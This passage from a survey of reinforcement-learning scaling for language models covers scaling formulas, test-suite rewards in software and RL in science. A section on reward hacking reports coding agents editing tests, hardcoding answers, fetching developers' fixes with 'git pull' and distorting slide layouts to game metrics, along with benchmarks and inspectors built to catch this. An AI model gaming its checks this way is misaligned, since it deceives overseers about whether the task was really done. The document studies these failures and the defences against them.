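| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | ScaleRL formula | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.7% | 33.4% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 47.3% | 47.6% |
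| 10 | 57.3% | 64.1% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 87.7% |

Over the fourfold range at the top of the table, the two formulas differ by 0.3 points, much less than the variation between repeated runs. By ten times C_mid, the log-linear line is already above the ceiling, and at about 330 times it passes 100%, which is impossible. A log-linear law can therefore describe the middle of training well but can't hold indefinitely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both formulas to the same runs and found that predictions held up well to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less well in coding and planning.

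Meta reported log-linear growth for Muse Spark on its training problems, but only "smooth" improvement on problems the model had not seen. Meta measured training in steps, and a step uses more compute when answers are longer. The company penalised Muse Spark for thinking too long, and on some tests, including a mathematics contest, its answers grew longer, then much shorter, then longer again. Growth that is log-linear in steps might therefore not be log-linear in compute.

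Shen and colleagues derived the log-linear law as an approximation to the ScaleRL formula because most of their runs were too short to show a ceiling. They studied what determines its slope by training many small models, with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, on different amounts of text. Models pretrained on more text gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. How well a model predicted text before RL was also an excellent guide to its pass rate afterwards. For one model size, the runs were long enough to estimate ceilings, and better-pretrained models had higher ones.

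*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives a third formula, in which the failure rate (1 minus the pass rate) falls as a power of compute. It is based on 63 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, trained on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. If ten times the compute reduces failures from 60% to 48%, for example, the next tenfold increase reduces them to about 38%, because each step removes a fifth of the remaining failures. The exponent was larger for larger models but grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. A fit to the smaller models predicted the largest model's results well, and the formula also fitted a second family of models from another developer.

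Tan and colleagues' formula has no ceiling below 100%, whereas the ScaleRL study estimated lower ceilings. This difference can't be tested with Tan's results, because the best models passed only about 59% of the test problems, well below the pass rates at which a power law and a levelling curve would give clearly different predictions. A similar power law, fitted to half of the longest ScaleRL run, wrongly predicted a ceiling of 100%. The ScaleRL ceilings are better supported because that team kept training until the curve flattened.

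### Is the game different, or only the measure?

Elo ratings in Hex rise in a straight line until play is perfect, while pass rates in mathematics level off. Simple algebra can show that part of this difference comes from how researchers measure performance in each.

If a Hex learner with training compute C always plays the same opponent, whose training compute is C_mid, the formula for Hex gives the learner a win rate of 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^α). This is the ScaleRL formula with R₀ = 0, A = 1 and B = α. With Hex's α of 1.25, the learner wins 50% of games when its compute equals the opponent's, 95% with ten times as much and 99.7% with a hundred times as much. The win rate levels off only because it cannot exceed 100%, and the learner's Elo rating still rises by 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute.

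A fixed problem set is like an opponent that never improves, so gains in the pass rate would slow even if the model's skill grew as steadily as a Hex player's. But this can't explain why the language models stopped near 61% or 65%, since a Hex player's win rate against a fixed opponent approaches 100%. 65% can't be the highest possible pass rate on the problem set either, because Scout reached about 71%.

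A ceiling of this kind would also show up in Elo ratings. Zheng and colleagues rated single-player agents by comparing their scores on the same levels, and two versions of a language model could be compared the same way on a list of problems. If the later version solves everything the earlier one did, plus one more problem in every hundred, it wins 1% of the comparisons and ties the rest. Counting each tie as half a win, it scores 50.5%, a lead of about 3.5 Elo points. If that gain took ten times the compute, the Elo line would be nearly flat too.

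Chess can help separate the effect of the subject from that of the measure, because researchers can also turn the game into a problem set. Shen and colleagues pretrained models on records of human games, then used RL on 156,000 chess puzzles, with no self-play. A model earned a reward only if every move matched the stored solution, and its score was its pass rate on 1,480 other puzzles. As in mathematics, each tenfold increase in compute brought roughly equal gains, which flattened where the strongest models had nearly mastered the easier puzzles. Chess itself evidently doesn't guarantee an Elo-like line, though the comparison with AlphaZero is imperfect because these models differ from it in several ways at once, including the lack of a separate search program. When the team repeated the experiment with mathematics and a language model of 1 billion parameters, longer pretraining again led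 to higher pass rates and steeper gains.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the fixed problem set matters. The study used about 120,000 GPU-hours to examine how to divide a given amount of compute. The number of answers a model writes in training is the number of problems in each update, times the attempts at each problem, times the number of updates. The best number of attempts at each problem rose with the compute budget, but only up to a point. With 6,000 problems of moderate difficulty, 512 attempts was best, and even 2,048 did no better. With only 500 problems, 256 was best, and going to 512 made the model worse on new problems because it had begun to overfit, learning things that helped only with the training problems. The paper compares this to supervised learning, where a larger model stops improving unless it also gets more data.

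Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant while reducing the number of different problems. Repeating each problem up to 25 times made no noticeable difference to the result, but at 100 repetitions the models overfitted. A problem set can thus supply more training than its size suggests, but eventually somebody has to write new, harder problems. In self-play, the program generates these itself, using some computing time.

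The contrast with games is therefore partly an effect of the measure and partly real. The pass rate on any test with a fixed standard would flatten as it neared 100%. A ceiling well below 100% reflects the model, the training recipe and the supply of problems, and a developer can raise it by improving any of them. It is still unclear whether a steady stream of suitable problems would produce a straight Elo line for a language model. Zheng and colleagues point out that existing studies of language models measure particular quantities, such as the pass rate on one dataset, which makes it hard to compare their slopes with those from games.

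### What a tenfold increase buys

Predictable gains can still require too much compute to be worthwhile. In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that language models improve very little with each tenfold increase in RL compute, and that the period when they could improve with little added compute was nearly over.

Ord began with two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. They plot scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, against RL compute and against inference compute, which the model uses to write its answers. The compute axes had no numbers, but Ord judged that each covered about a hundredfold range. A hundred times more RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundred times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to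 80%. Since the slope for RL was about half as steep, going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, fitted this estimate. It showed a 10,000-fold increase raising the score on another version of the contest from about 26% to 88%.

Treating the contest as a fixed opponent loosely converts these figures to the Elo scale used for games. Going from 26% to 88% multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by about 21. Over four tenfold increases in compute, that gives an exponent of 0.33, or about 130 Elo points per tenfold increase, compared with 220 in Connect Four and 500 in Hex. The comparison probably somewhat understates the language model's improvement, because the contest mixes easy and hard problems, which flattens the average pass-rate curve. It still supports Ord's impression of a shallow slope.

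Ord argues that RL looked like a bargain despite its poor returns because companies started from almost nothing. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times pretraining compute. A chart shown at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its developer, xAI, was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the step from one numbered GPT model to the next would need about a million times more RL compute, which no company could afford. Future gains would then have to come mainly from longer answers, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model.

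The research group Epoch AI found the observation interesting but doubted how much it could support, because the axes had no numbers, there were few data points, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Its more important objection was that better methods can shift the whole curve, citing the ScaleRL comparison of recipes. The rounding fix, for example, raised a ceiling by nine points without any more training. At Ord's slope of about 16 points per tenfold increase, gaining nine points would take between three and four times the compute, although the two tests are different. Researchers can't count on finding better methods, however, and ScaleRL's results suggest that some of them only repair faults.

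In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the slope increased with the amount of pretraining, which is another reason not to treat it as a constant. The best share of compute to spend on RL also rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so the percentages may not apply to large ones. But the finding suggests that a company would do best to scale pretraining and RL together, whereas Ord's million-fold estimate comes from scaling RL alone.

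Muse Spark's log-linear gains match what Ord described, and such "smooth, predictable gains" can require a great deal of compute. But the penalty for long thinking led Muse Spark to solve some problems with far fewer tokens, after which it improved further by writing longer answers again. Training of this kind can therefore make a model cheaper to run, which Ord's forecast of steadily rising inference costs doesn't allow for.

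Developers have continued to spend more on RL since Ord wrote. In August 2026, Meta said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2 and trained the model in a wider range of environments (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). This is evidence that at least one large company still thought the returns were worth paying for when Ord expected them to be running out. But because Meta also changed the variety of tasks and trained the model alongside its new coding tool, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from compute alone.

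## Software: when the reward is a test suite

Code suits RL better than most work does because a computer can run it and compare the result with the expected one. Developers already write automatic tests that do this, so a reward seems to be already available. But passing the tests is only part of the job. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the clear score of a game with the competing goals of software, where a program can behave correctly and still be insecure, slow or hard to read.

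### One task, from issue to reward

Most training tasks come from GitHub, a website that stores each software project's files and their history in a repository. A user reports a problem by opening an issue, and a developer answers with a pull request, which contains a change to the code and often tests for it. To make a training task, engineers take the repository as it stood before the change and put it in a container, an isolated environment with all the software the project needs to run.

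The language model then works as an agent, searching files, running commands, editing code and reading the results over many small steps. When it stops, a program applies its edits (the patch) to the project and runs tests that the agent never saw. Some of these tests failed before the developer's change and must now pass. Others passed before and must still pass. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The agent gets this single number only after tens or hundreds of steps, so it is unclear which of them helped. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem in *SWE-TRACE* by scoring the steps as well.

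*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task based on an issue from pandas, a Python library for handling data. The task was to add a warning for anyone who used an outdated way of loading JSON, a common text format. All eight of the model's attempts added a warning, but only two passed. A hidden test required the original developer's exact sentence, which the issue never gave. The two passing attempts reproduced it, and four of the others failed only that test.

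The average reward was 0.25, so each passing attempt counted as +0.75 and each failing one as −0.25. The update therefore made four reasonable fixes less likely because of the wording of a warning.

As in a closed game, engineers can run many copies of the environment in parallel, though this costs more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a US AI company, describes a training run in which a model made over 100 million attempts at software, mathematics and other tasks in four weeks, on about 10,500 graphics processors. The median attempt took 12 minutes. At that length, the attempts would take more than 2,000 years if run one after another. Attempts at software tasks also vary widely in length, and roughly one training step in five included an attempt that had lasted over six hours.

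Software also allows exact resets, as games do. A container can restart from the same files as often as training requires, and a program can also return to a point in the middle of an attempt. The method in *SPROUT* (2026) goes back to an earlier step, adds a hint about what to do next and lets the agent continue from there. With an existing model, GPT-5.6 Luna, it solved 85.8% of tasks in the software benchmark DeepSWE. When it went back without adding hints, it solved 49.6%.

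Software lacks the exact score that games provide. Tests can be badly chosen, and containers sometimes crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Zhipu AI on its language model, says that the company records why each attempt failed and excludes crashes from training, because otherwise the model would learn from the instability of its environment.

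### What more environments buy

Unlike a self-play opponent, a software environment (a container with an issue and tests) has to be built by people or other programs. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a container set-up and a test script for each of about 572,000 pull requests. The researchers kept an environment only if its tests failed on the old code and passed with the developer's change. The 45,320 environments that remained cost $891,000 to build, or about $20 each.

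Fu and colleagues then found that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-screened GitHub issues, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training steps. This held for two sizes of model and two sets of agent tools, with no sign of levelling off. But the models learned by imitation rather than RL. Another model, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7, tried each task four times, and the models trained on its successful attempts at the tasks it had solved once or twice. The comparison also covers only about 200 to 544 steps, less than a threefold range, which is too narrow to rule out a ceiling.

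Results depended on the source of the environments as well as the amount of training. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% after training on the new collection and 50.2% after training on an older one, SWE-rebench. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the scores were closer, at 66.0% and 63.4%.

Zhipu AI built more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages and used them to train GLM-5 with RL. GLM-5 scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, four points higher than GLM-4.7. But GLM-5 also had about twice as many parameters and a longer pretraining run, so it is unclear from the score how much the environments contributed.

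In *EnvHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly varied the number of environments an agent practised in, up to 300. They customised environments by leaving the original tests alone and adding a layer of software that changes what the agent starts with, may do or can see, according to the weaknesses it has just shown. With no practice, the agent solved 47.67% of the SWE-bench Verified problems held back for testing. After 300 environments, it solved 54.79% if they were customised, 52.13% if they were the originals and 50.37% if a program had generated them. The score with customised environments was still rising when the other two had flattened.

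That resembles self-play, since the difficulty adjusts to the learner. But EnvHarness didn't train the model on software. It turned the model's attempts into written advice, which the model consulted on later problems. In the main comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the advantage over the original environments was 2.7 points, about the same as the difference between repeated runs.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the larger public RL runs. A model already fine-tuned on examples practised on about 120,000 environments and improved significantly on two software benchmarks. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), RL with a pass-or-fail reward raised a 30-billion-parameter model from about 32% to a peak of 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends SWE-bench to other programming languages.

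Reflection's run comes closest to showing how software scores scale with compute. The company reports that scores kept rising as it added RL compute, "with no sign of a plateau". On DeepSWE, the model solved 35% of tasks when 79% of the run was over and 41% at the end. If compute was used at a constant rate, the last stretch multiplied the total by 1.27, about a tenth of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a full tenfold increase would add nearly 60 points, which no model could sustain. The gain more likely came from a harder set of software tasks that Reflection introduced at the 83% mark. Scores kept rising partly because engineers supplied harder tasks, whereas in self-play the opponent gets harder automatically.

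Maintaining a supply of suitable tasks takes a lot of work. Reflection started with several million tasks and discarded most of them to reach about one million that were hard and reliable enough. The ScaleRL formula also fitted results on code, but on a stable set of short programming problems, whereas Reflection changed its mixture of tasks five times.

The reward affects how long training keeps improving a model. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), most of the repair tasks had no working container, so another AI model judged the patches. Training typically converged within 40 to 50 steps, and the average score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 41.9% to 44.3% with one set of tools and by one percentage point with another.

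The method itself can also fail to carry over unchanged. The *SPROUT* researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a standard RL method and with their own, on the same tasks:

| Benchmark | Before RL | Standard method | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

The standard method made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks. The model improved only on the benchmark most like its training tasks, which are GitHub issues. Terminal-Bench, by contrast, consists of varied command-line tasks.

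It is also unclear whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve ones it can already solve more reliably. In *SWE-Master* (2026), RL raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4% with one attempt per problem. With eight attempts, the model scored 70.8% with RL and 70.2% without it. By contrast, *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the code editor Cursor, shows the average score and the best score out of several attempts rising together throughout training. Cursor started from a model with about a trillion parameters and never trained on the same problem twice, and either fact might explain the difference.

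### Right code that fails, wrong code that passes

The usual check on a new environment, which Fu and colleagues also used, proves that a solution exists, but not that every correct solution passes the tests or that only correct ones pass.

Zhang and colleagues checked both for SWE-Gym, a widely used collection of training tasks. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each requirement in the tests and flagged any that might fail a correct patch. A flagged test counted only if a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue, ran the test, and saw the fix fail. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had at least one test that failed a reasonable fix. In about half of these cases the test required behaviour that the issue didn't specify. Others depended on the name of an internal function, an exact string like the pandas warning, or an arbitrary design choice.

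Among tasks that the starting model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. An engineer looking only at pass rates would conclude that the unsolved tasks were very hard, not that their tests were faulty. In one of these tasks, from a project called moto, adding a single sentence to the issue raised the model's passes from zero to seven out of eight.

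AI models made the first judgement, and human judgements give their verdicts some support. Human annotators in an earlier project had labelled the tasks for mismatches between issue and fix, and their labels show the same contrast (61% against 21%). Two of the researchers also examined 45 flagged requirements without knowing the verdicts, and agreed that 33 of them went beyond what the issue or the code specified.

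Many RL recipes discard tasks that the model never solves. Zhang and colleagues found that this filter misses the faulty tasks that affect training. A task that the model fails in all eight attempts wastes compute but does no harm, because the model learns nothing from it. The model does learn from faulty tasks that it sometimes solves. These made up 17% of the original tasks and supplied nearly 20% of the groups of attempts that changed the model.

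To measure the damage, the team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 tasks, three times for each set, and tested it on problems from other repositories:

| Tasks used for training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
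| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the original tasks did not improve scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.7 points higher than the original tasks did on SWE-bench Pro and 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. The differences are modest and individual runs overlap somewhat, but the two task sets were the same size and almost equally hard, so better rewards are the most likely cause.

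The opposite error, wrong code that passes, was also common. Of 1,854 different patches that passed the tests on audited tasks, 26.1% were wrong by a strict standard, which required both AI models to call the patch incorrect and a program to show that it broke something that had worked before. Another 37.3% were uncertain. The team wrote extra tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches and trained again with them, but benchmark scores hardly changed, as the last row of the table shows. However, the benchmarks' own tests also let wrong patches through, so they couldn't have shown an improvement.

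The same faults led OpenAI to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, the field's best-known benchmark. The benchmark dates from 2024, when people screened out tasks whose tests might reject valid solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the tasks that models still often failed and found that most of them had such tests, according to Zhang and colleagues. It also found that leading models could reproduce the original developers' patches from memory, according to Cursor. High scores therefore depended partly on whether a model had seen the answers and partly on whether it could guess unstated requirements. In an audit published in July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken.

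### What more training does to an imperfect score

A test suite is a proxy reward, unlike the result of a game of Hex, so a stronger learner may get better at the programming task or at raising its score in ways unrelated to the task.

Jacob Hilton, whose work on single-player games appeared earlier, studied this with Leo Gao and John Schulman in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large model as the true judge, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then trained a language model to please the imitations. The proxy score kept improving while the true score rose, peaked and fell. For RL they fitted

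true score = d(a − b log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Here a is the benefit of the first improvements, and b is the rate at which the proxy and the goal come apart.

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true score is 1 at d = 1 and 2 × (1 − 0.35), or about 1.31, at d = 2. It peaks where the slope, a − b − b log d, is zero. There log d = 1, so d is about 2.7 and the score is 1.36. The score falls to 0.98 by d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 7.4, where log d = 2. At that point the benefit of training is gone, though the proxy score may be higher than ever.

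A better proxy makes the peak later and higher. Halving the rate of error b from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20 and raises its height, the best result that training can reach, from 1.36 to 5.0. This explains why a company might spend as much effort on checking its tests as on collecting more of them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived the formula for AI judges of written answers, so the constants would have to be measured again for a test suite. Zhang and colleagues' runs roughly follow the predicted shape. On a set of 100 development problems, the model trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% after 80. The model trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%. With only 100 problems, part of the fall could be chance.

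Their other measurements show no sign that the model was learning to exploit gaps in the tests. The extra tests caught about 19% of the passing patches on the affected tasks at both the start and the end of training. However, the run was short and the model was small, and a more capable model trained for longer can find more shortcuts.

### Earning the reward without doing the job

A wrong patch that passes the tests may be an honest mistake, but reward hacking in code also includes more blatant cheating, such as editing the tests, writing the expected answers into the program, or looking up the developer's fix. Fu and colleagues had to discard every example in which GLM-4.7 ran "git pull", which can fetch the repaired version of a project from the internet.

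*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) measures how readily agents do such things by altering tests to contradict the written description of the task. An agent can pass only by cheating, so the pass rate is the rate of cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks adapted from SWE-bench. Hiding the tests from the agent nearly eliminated the cheating.

Hidden tests are standard in the training tasks described above, and the remaining defences address subtler tricks. At Reflection, a separate container grades each patch so that the agent cannot tamper with the grading, and engineers delete any repository history recorded after the original fix. A second AI model then inspects every patch that passes the tests. If it finds a hack, the attempt receives the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. The engineers had to revise the inspector's instructions during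 the run because the agent kept finding new hacks. The inspector is also a proxy, but engineers can correct it during training.

Other developers repaired the scoring program. Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 to produce presentation slides as web pages and based part of the reward on measurements of the finished layout. The model learned to get good measurements by cutting off text that was too long or distorting the spacing. After the engineers closed these loopholes and trained the model further, the share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92%, and people preferred its slides to those of GLM-4.5 in about two thirds of comparisons. The second figure matters more because it came from people, not from the program the model had exploited.

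Even when an agent doesn't cheat, its code can pass the tests and still fall short of what a developer wants from a colleague. The maintainers who run an open-source project decide which changes to merge into the program. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an agent that attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the changes METR reviewed was ready to merge. They lacked tests of their own, broke the project's formatting rules or were poorly written.

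FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades code changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. In Anthropic's comparison in November, its model Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%. METR tested an agent more than a year older on different tasks, so the two results can't be read as a trend. Still, the best available models now write code that a maintainer would accept about half the time on a benchmark designed to be difficult.

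Cursor has found that a model's scores on public benchmarks often match its usefulness only loosely. Its own test, CursorBench, draws on real sessions by its engineers, whose requests are bigger and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Its description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055. Cursor therefore grades code quality and the agent's behaviour as well as correctness, and it adds rewards for these in training. It also watches for odd habits that the main reward produces. Once, the model began to put long stretches of its reasoning into code comments, and another time it stopped using any tool except the command line.

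### Which tasks improved fastest

If the reward is what limits RL in software, the tasks with the most trustworthy tests should have gained the most. Masud and colleagues sort software work by the available reward. Tests for writing a function from a description, or for translating a program into another language, are quick to run and fairly faithful. Tests for fixing an issue in a large repository are slow and incomplete. For explaining code in plain English, training programs usually compare the text with a reference, and for finding security flaws they often rely on human labels.

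Published scores support this order only in part. Between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, the ratio of successes to failures rose by a factor of 1.2 on SWE-bench Verified, 1.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.5 on CyberGym, a security benchmark that checks whether an attack triggers a known flaw. In the *SPROUT* results, the same ratio more than tripled on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard but rose by only 16% on DeepSWE. All of these benchmarks use automatic checks, so the scores don't measure progress on work that nobody can check. Public scores can't settle the question, because tasks without tests seldom become benchmarks.

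A better comparison keeps the model and the method the same and changes only the subject. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to read several attempted solutions to a problem and pick a correct one. The reward came from an exact mathematical check in one run and from unit tests, which test small pieces of a program, in the other. On a 2024 mathematics contest, RL raised the share of problems where the model chose correctly from 48.8% to 65%. A perfect chooser would have reached 70%, so RL closed about three quarters of the gap. On programming problems, RL raised the share from 34.7% to 36.8%, closing about a fifth of the gap to the 45.6% a perfect chooser would have reached.

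Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this partly to the noisier rewards from unit tests. They also think judging code is harder because it requires attention to unusual inputs, running time and many implementation details. The mathematics run gives some support to the first explanation, because the model trained only on mathematics chose correctly among programs 36.5% of the time, almost as often as the model trained on programs.

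## Science: when feedback is slow or costly

Answers are easier to check in some sciences than in others, and the differences are even larger than between mathematics and programming. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, while a proposed drug may need years of laboratory and clinical work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where programs can generate and score huge numbers of candidates at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. What RL has achieved in a science so far depends largely on how researchers in that science check answers.

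### Proofs that a program can check

In 2022 Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) into a single-player game. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications by the usual method, but Volker Strassen found in 1969 that seven are enough. Researchers have looked for similar savings in larger cases ever since, because computers multiply matrices constantly. DeepMind's system, AlphaTensor, builds on AlphaZero's combination of a network and a search. Its game starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. On each move the player subtracts a simple pattern from the block, and the game ends when only zeros remain. Each move corresponds to one multiplication and has a reward of −1. Every finished game gives a working method, and shorter games give faster methods.

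AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications by playing a game. One version of the game had more than 10^33 possible moves at each turn, compared with 362 in Go. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. The previous best, 49, came from applying Strassen's method twice. It also lowered the record for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 to 76. Anyone can confirm that these methods work by expanding the formulas, but they aren't necessarily the best possible. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer soon cut AlphaTensor's method for 5×5 matrices of zeros and ones from 96 multiplications to 95 without using RL.

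DeepMind's AlphaProof did something similar for proofs in general. It works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. At each point, AlphaProof takes what remains to be proved and chooses a next step. Lean rejects invalid steps and reports when the proof is complete. To give AlphaProof enough practice, the developers automatically translated ordinary mathematical problems into 80 million Lean statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). Mistranslations do little harm, because AlphaProof can still practise by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements. For the hardest problems, it also generated millions of variations of each problem and trained on them before trying again.

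Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, equal to a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of them. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, but AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, and people translated the contest problems into Lean for it.

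Formal mathematics therefore gives a learner nearly everything a closed game does, with generated problems in place of an improving opponent. But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. It also doesn't check whether the theorem was worth proving.

AI systems have since moved well beyond school contests. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 17 fields, some with Lean proofs, according to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 机器之心. One unreleased model wrote them all, and each result used on average about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT's Pro thinking mode. A month earlier OpenAI had published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours. The report attributes much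 of this pace to the fact that mathematics has a built-in way to check results.

Those figures give the cost of running the model but not how OpenAI trained it, so they don't show how much RL contributed. A proof checker can supply rewards during training, but it can also pick out correct proofs when a finished model makes thousands of attempts. AlphaProof's published method shows that training with rewards from Lean works, but the 2026 results may owe as much to search by a finished model as to such training. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that automatic verification removed a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science, and that other sciences will speed up only as they remove their own bottlenecks.

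### When a calculation stands in for the result

Many problems in engineering and science have no exact checker, but a computer can estimate how good a solution is. Chip design is the most disputed example. Somebody has to place the large components in a section of a chip, mostly blocks of memory, before software can position the millions of small cells and route the wires between them. In *Nature* in 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described an RL agent that placed these components one at a time. Measuring a finished layout's speed and power use takes too long to do after every attempt, so the reward was a quick estimate that combined the length of the wiring with how crowded it would be. The team reported that in under six hours the agent produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts.

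A 2023 paper at ISPD, a chip-design conference, tested the method against alternatives and questioned its reported performance, and the chip designer Igor Markov later published a critical review. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the ISPD team had not run the method as published. They said the team skipped pre-training, in which the agent practises on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped training before the agent had finished improving. They also said the test chips were unlike modern ones.

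These are serious objections. An agent that has never seen another chip can't show what it learns from experience, and Khatri and colleagues found with language models that a recipe that leads early can fall behind later. But Google pre-trained its agent on its own confidential chip designs, so outsiders could not repeat the original experiment exactly. Goldie and colleagues also point out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used the method, now called AlphaChip, in its latest chips. This shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that RL beats older methods given the same time and compute, which was the critics' question. In Hex, Jones could settle such a question by playing the programs against each other.

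A learned model can also estimate the reward. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose better ways of training other models. Measuring the true reward, the improvement from carrying out a proposal, takes a whole training run. The researchers carried out some proposals and used the records to build a "research world model", which predicts the gain from a proposal with a single call to a language model. They also limited how much an extreme prediction could affect training, a sensible precaution because a policy can learn to exploit a predictor's errors, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found with AI judges.

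Some research happens entirely on a computer, where RL can use tests much as it does in software. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes a 320-billion-parameter model trained on research tasks that physicists wrote, with programs checking the results. On FrontierPhysics, BenchFlow's own benchmark of complete research projects, the model solved 4 of 56 tasks, or 7.1%, compared with 1.5% for the model it started from. On a benchmark covering several sciences, its score rose from 4.8% to 10.0%. The training may account for only part of these gains, because four tasks is a small number and the starting model was tested with a different set-up on both benchmarks, and with a shorter time limit on the second. The best model on FrontierPhysics, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 33.3%.

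### Learning from recorded experiments

Chemistry has a large stock of past results that a program can check answers against. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, used them to train ether0, a 24-billion-parameter language model from the research organisation FutureHouse. They wrote 640,730 problems about molecules, and chemists had made nearly all of these molecules. In one type of problem, the model receives the ingredients of a reaction and has to write the main product. In others, it has to work out a molecule's structure or change a molecule so that it dissolves more easily.

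Laboratory work contributed less to the reward than the size of the collection suggests. For about 29% of the problems, including those about solubility, a second AI model that predicts chemical behaviour checked the answer. For most of the others, a program checked whether the answer had the required structure or matched a recorded molecule. Only about 2.5% were about measured properties such as toxicity or smell, and these were multiple-choice because no program could score a new molecule accurately.

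The team first trained seven specialist models with RL, each on a group of related tasks. They then trained a single model to imitate the specialists' correct answers, and finally trained that model with RL on all the tasks. The last stage took 384 GPUs four days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours, a little over a third of Khatri and colleagues' longest run. At times the model learned nothing from up to 90% of the problems because all its attempts at each one received the same reward. The team then kept a pool of problems that had recently produced both right and wrong answers and sampled from it more often.

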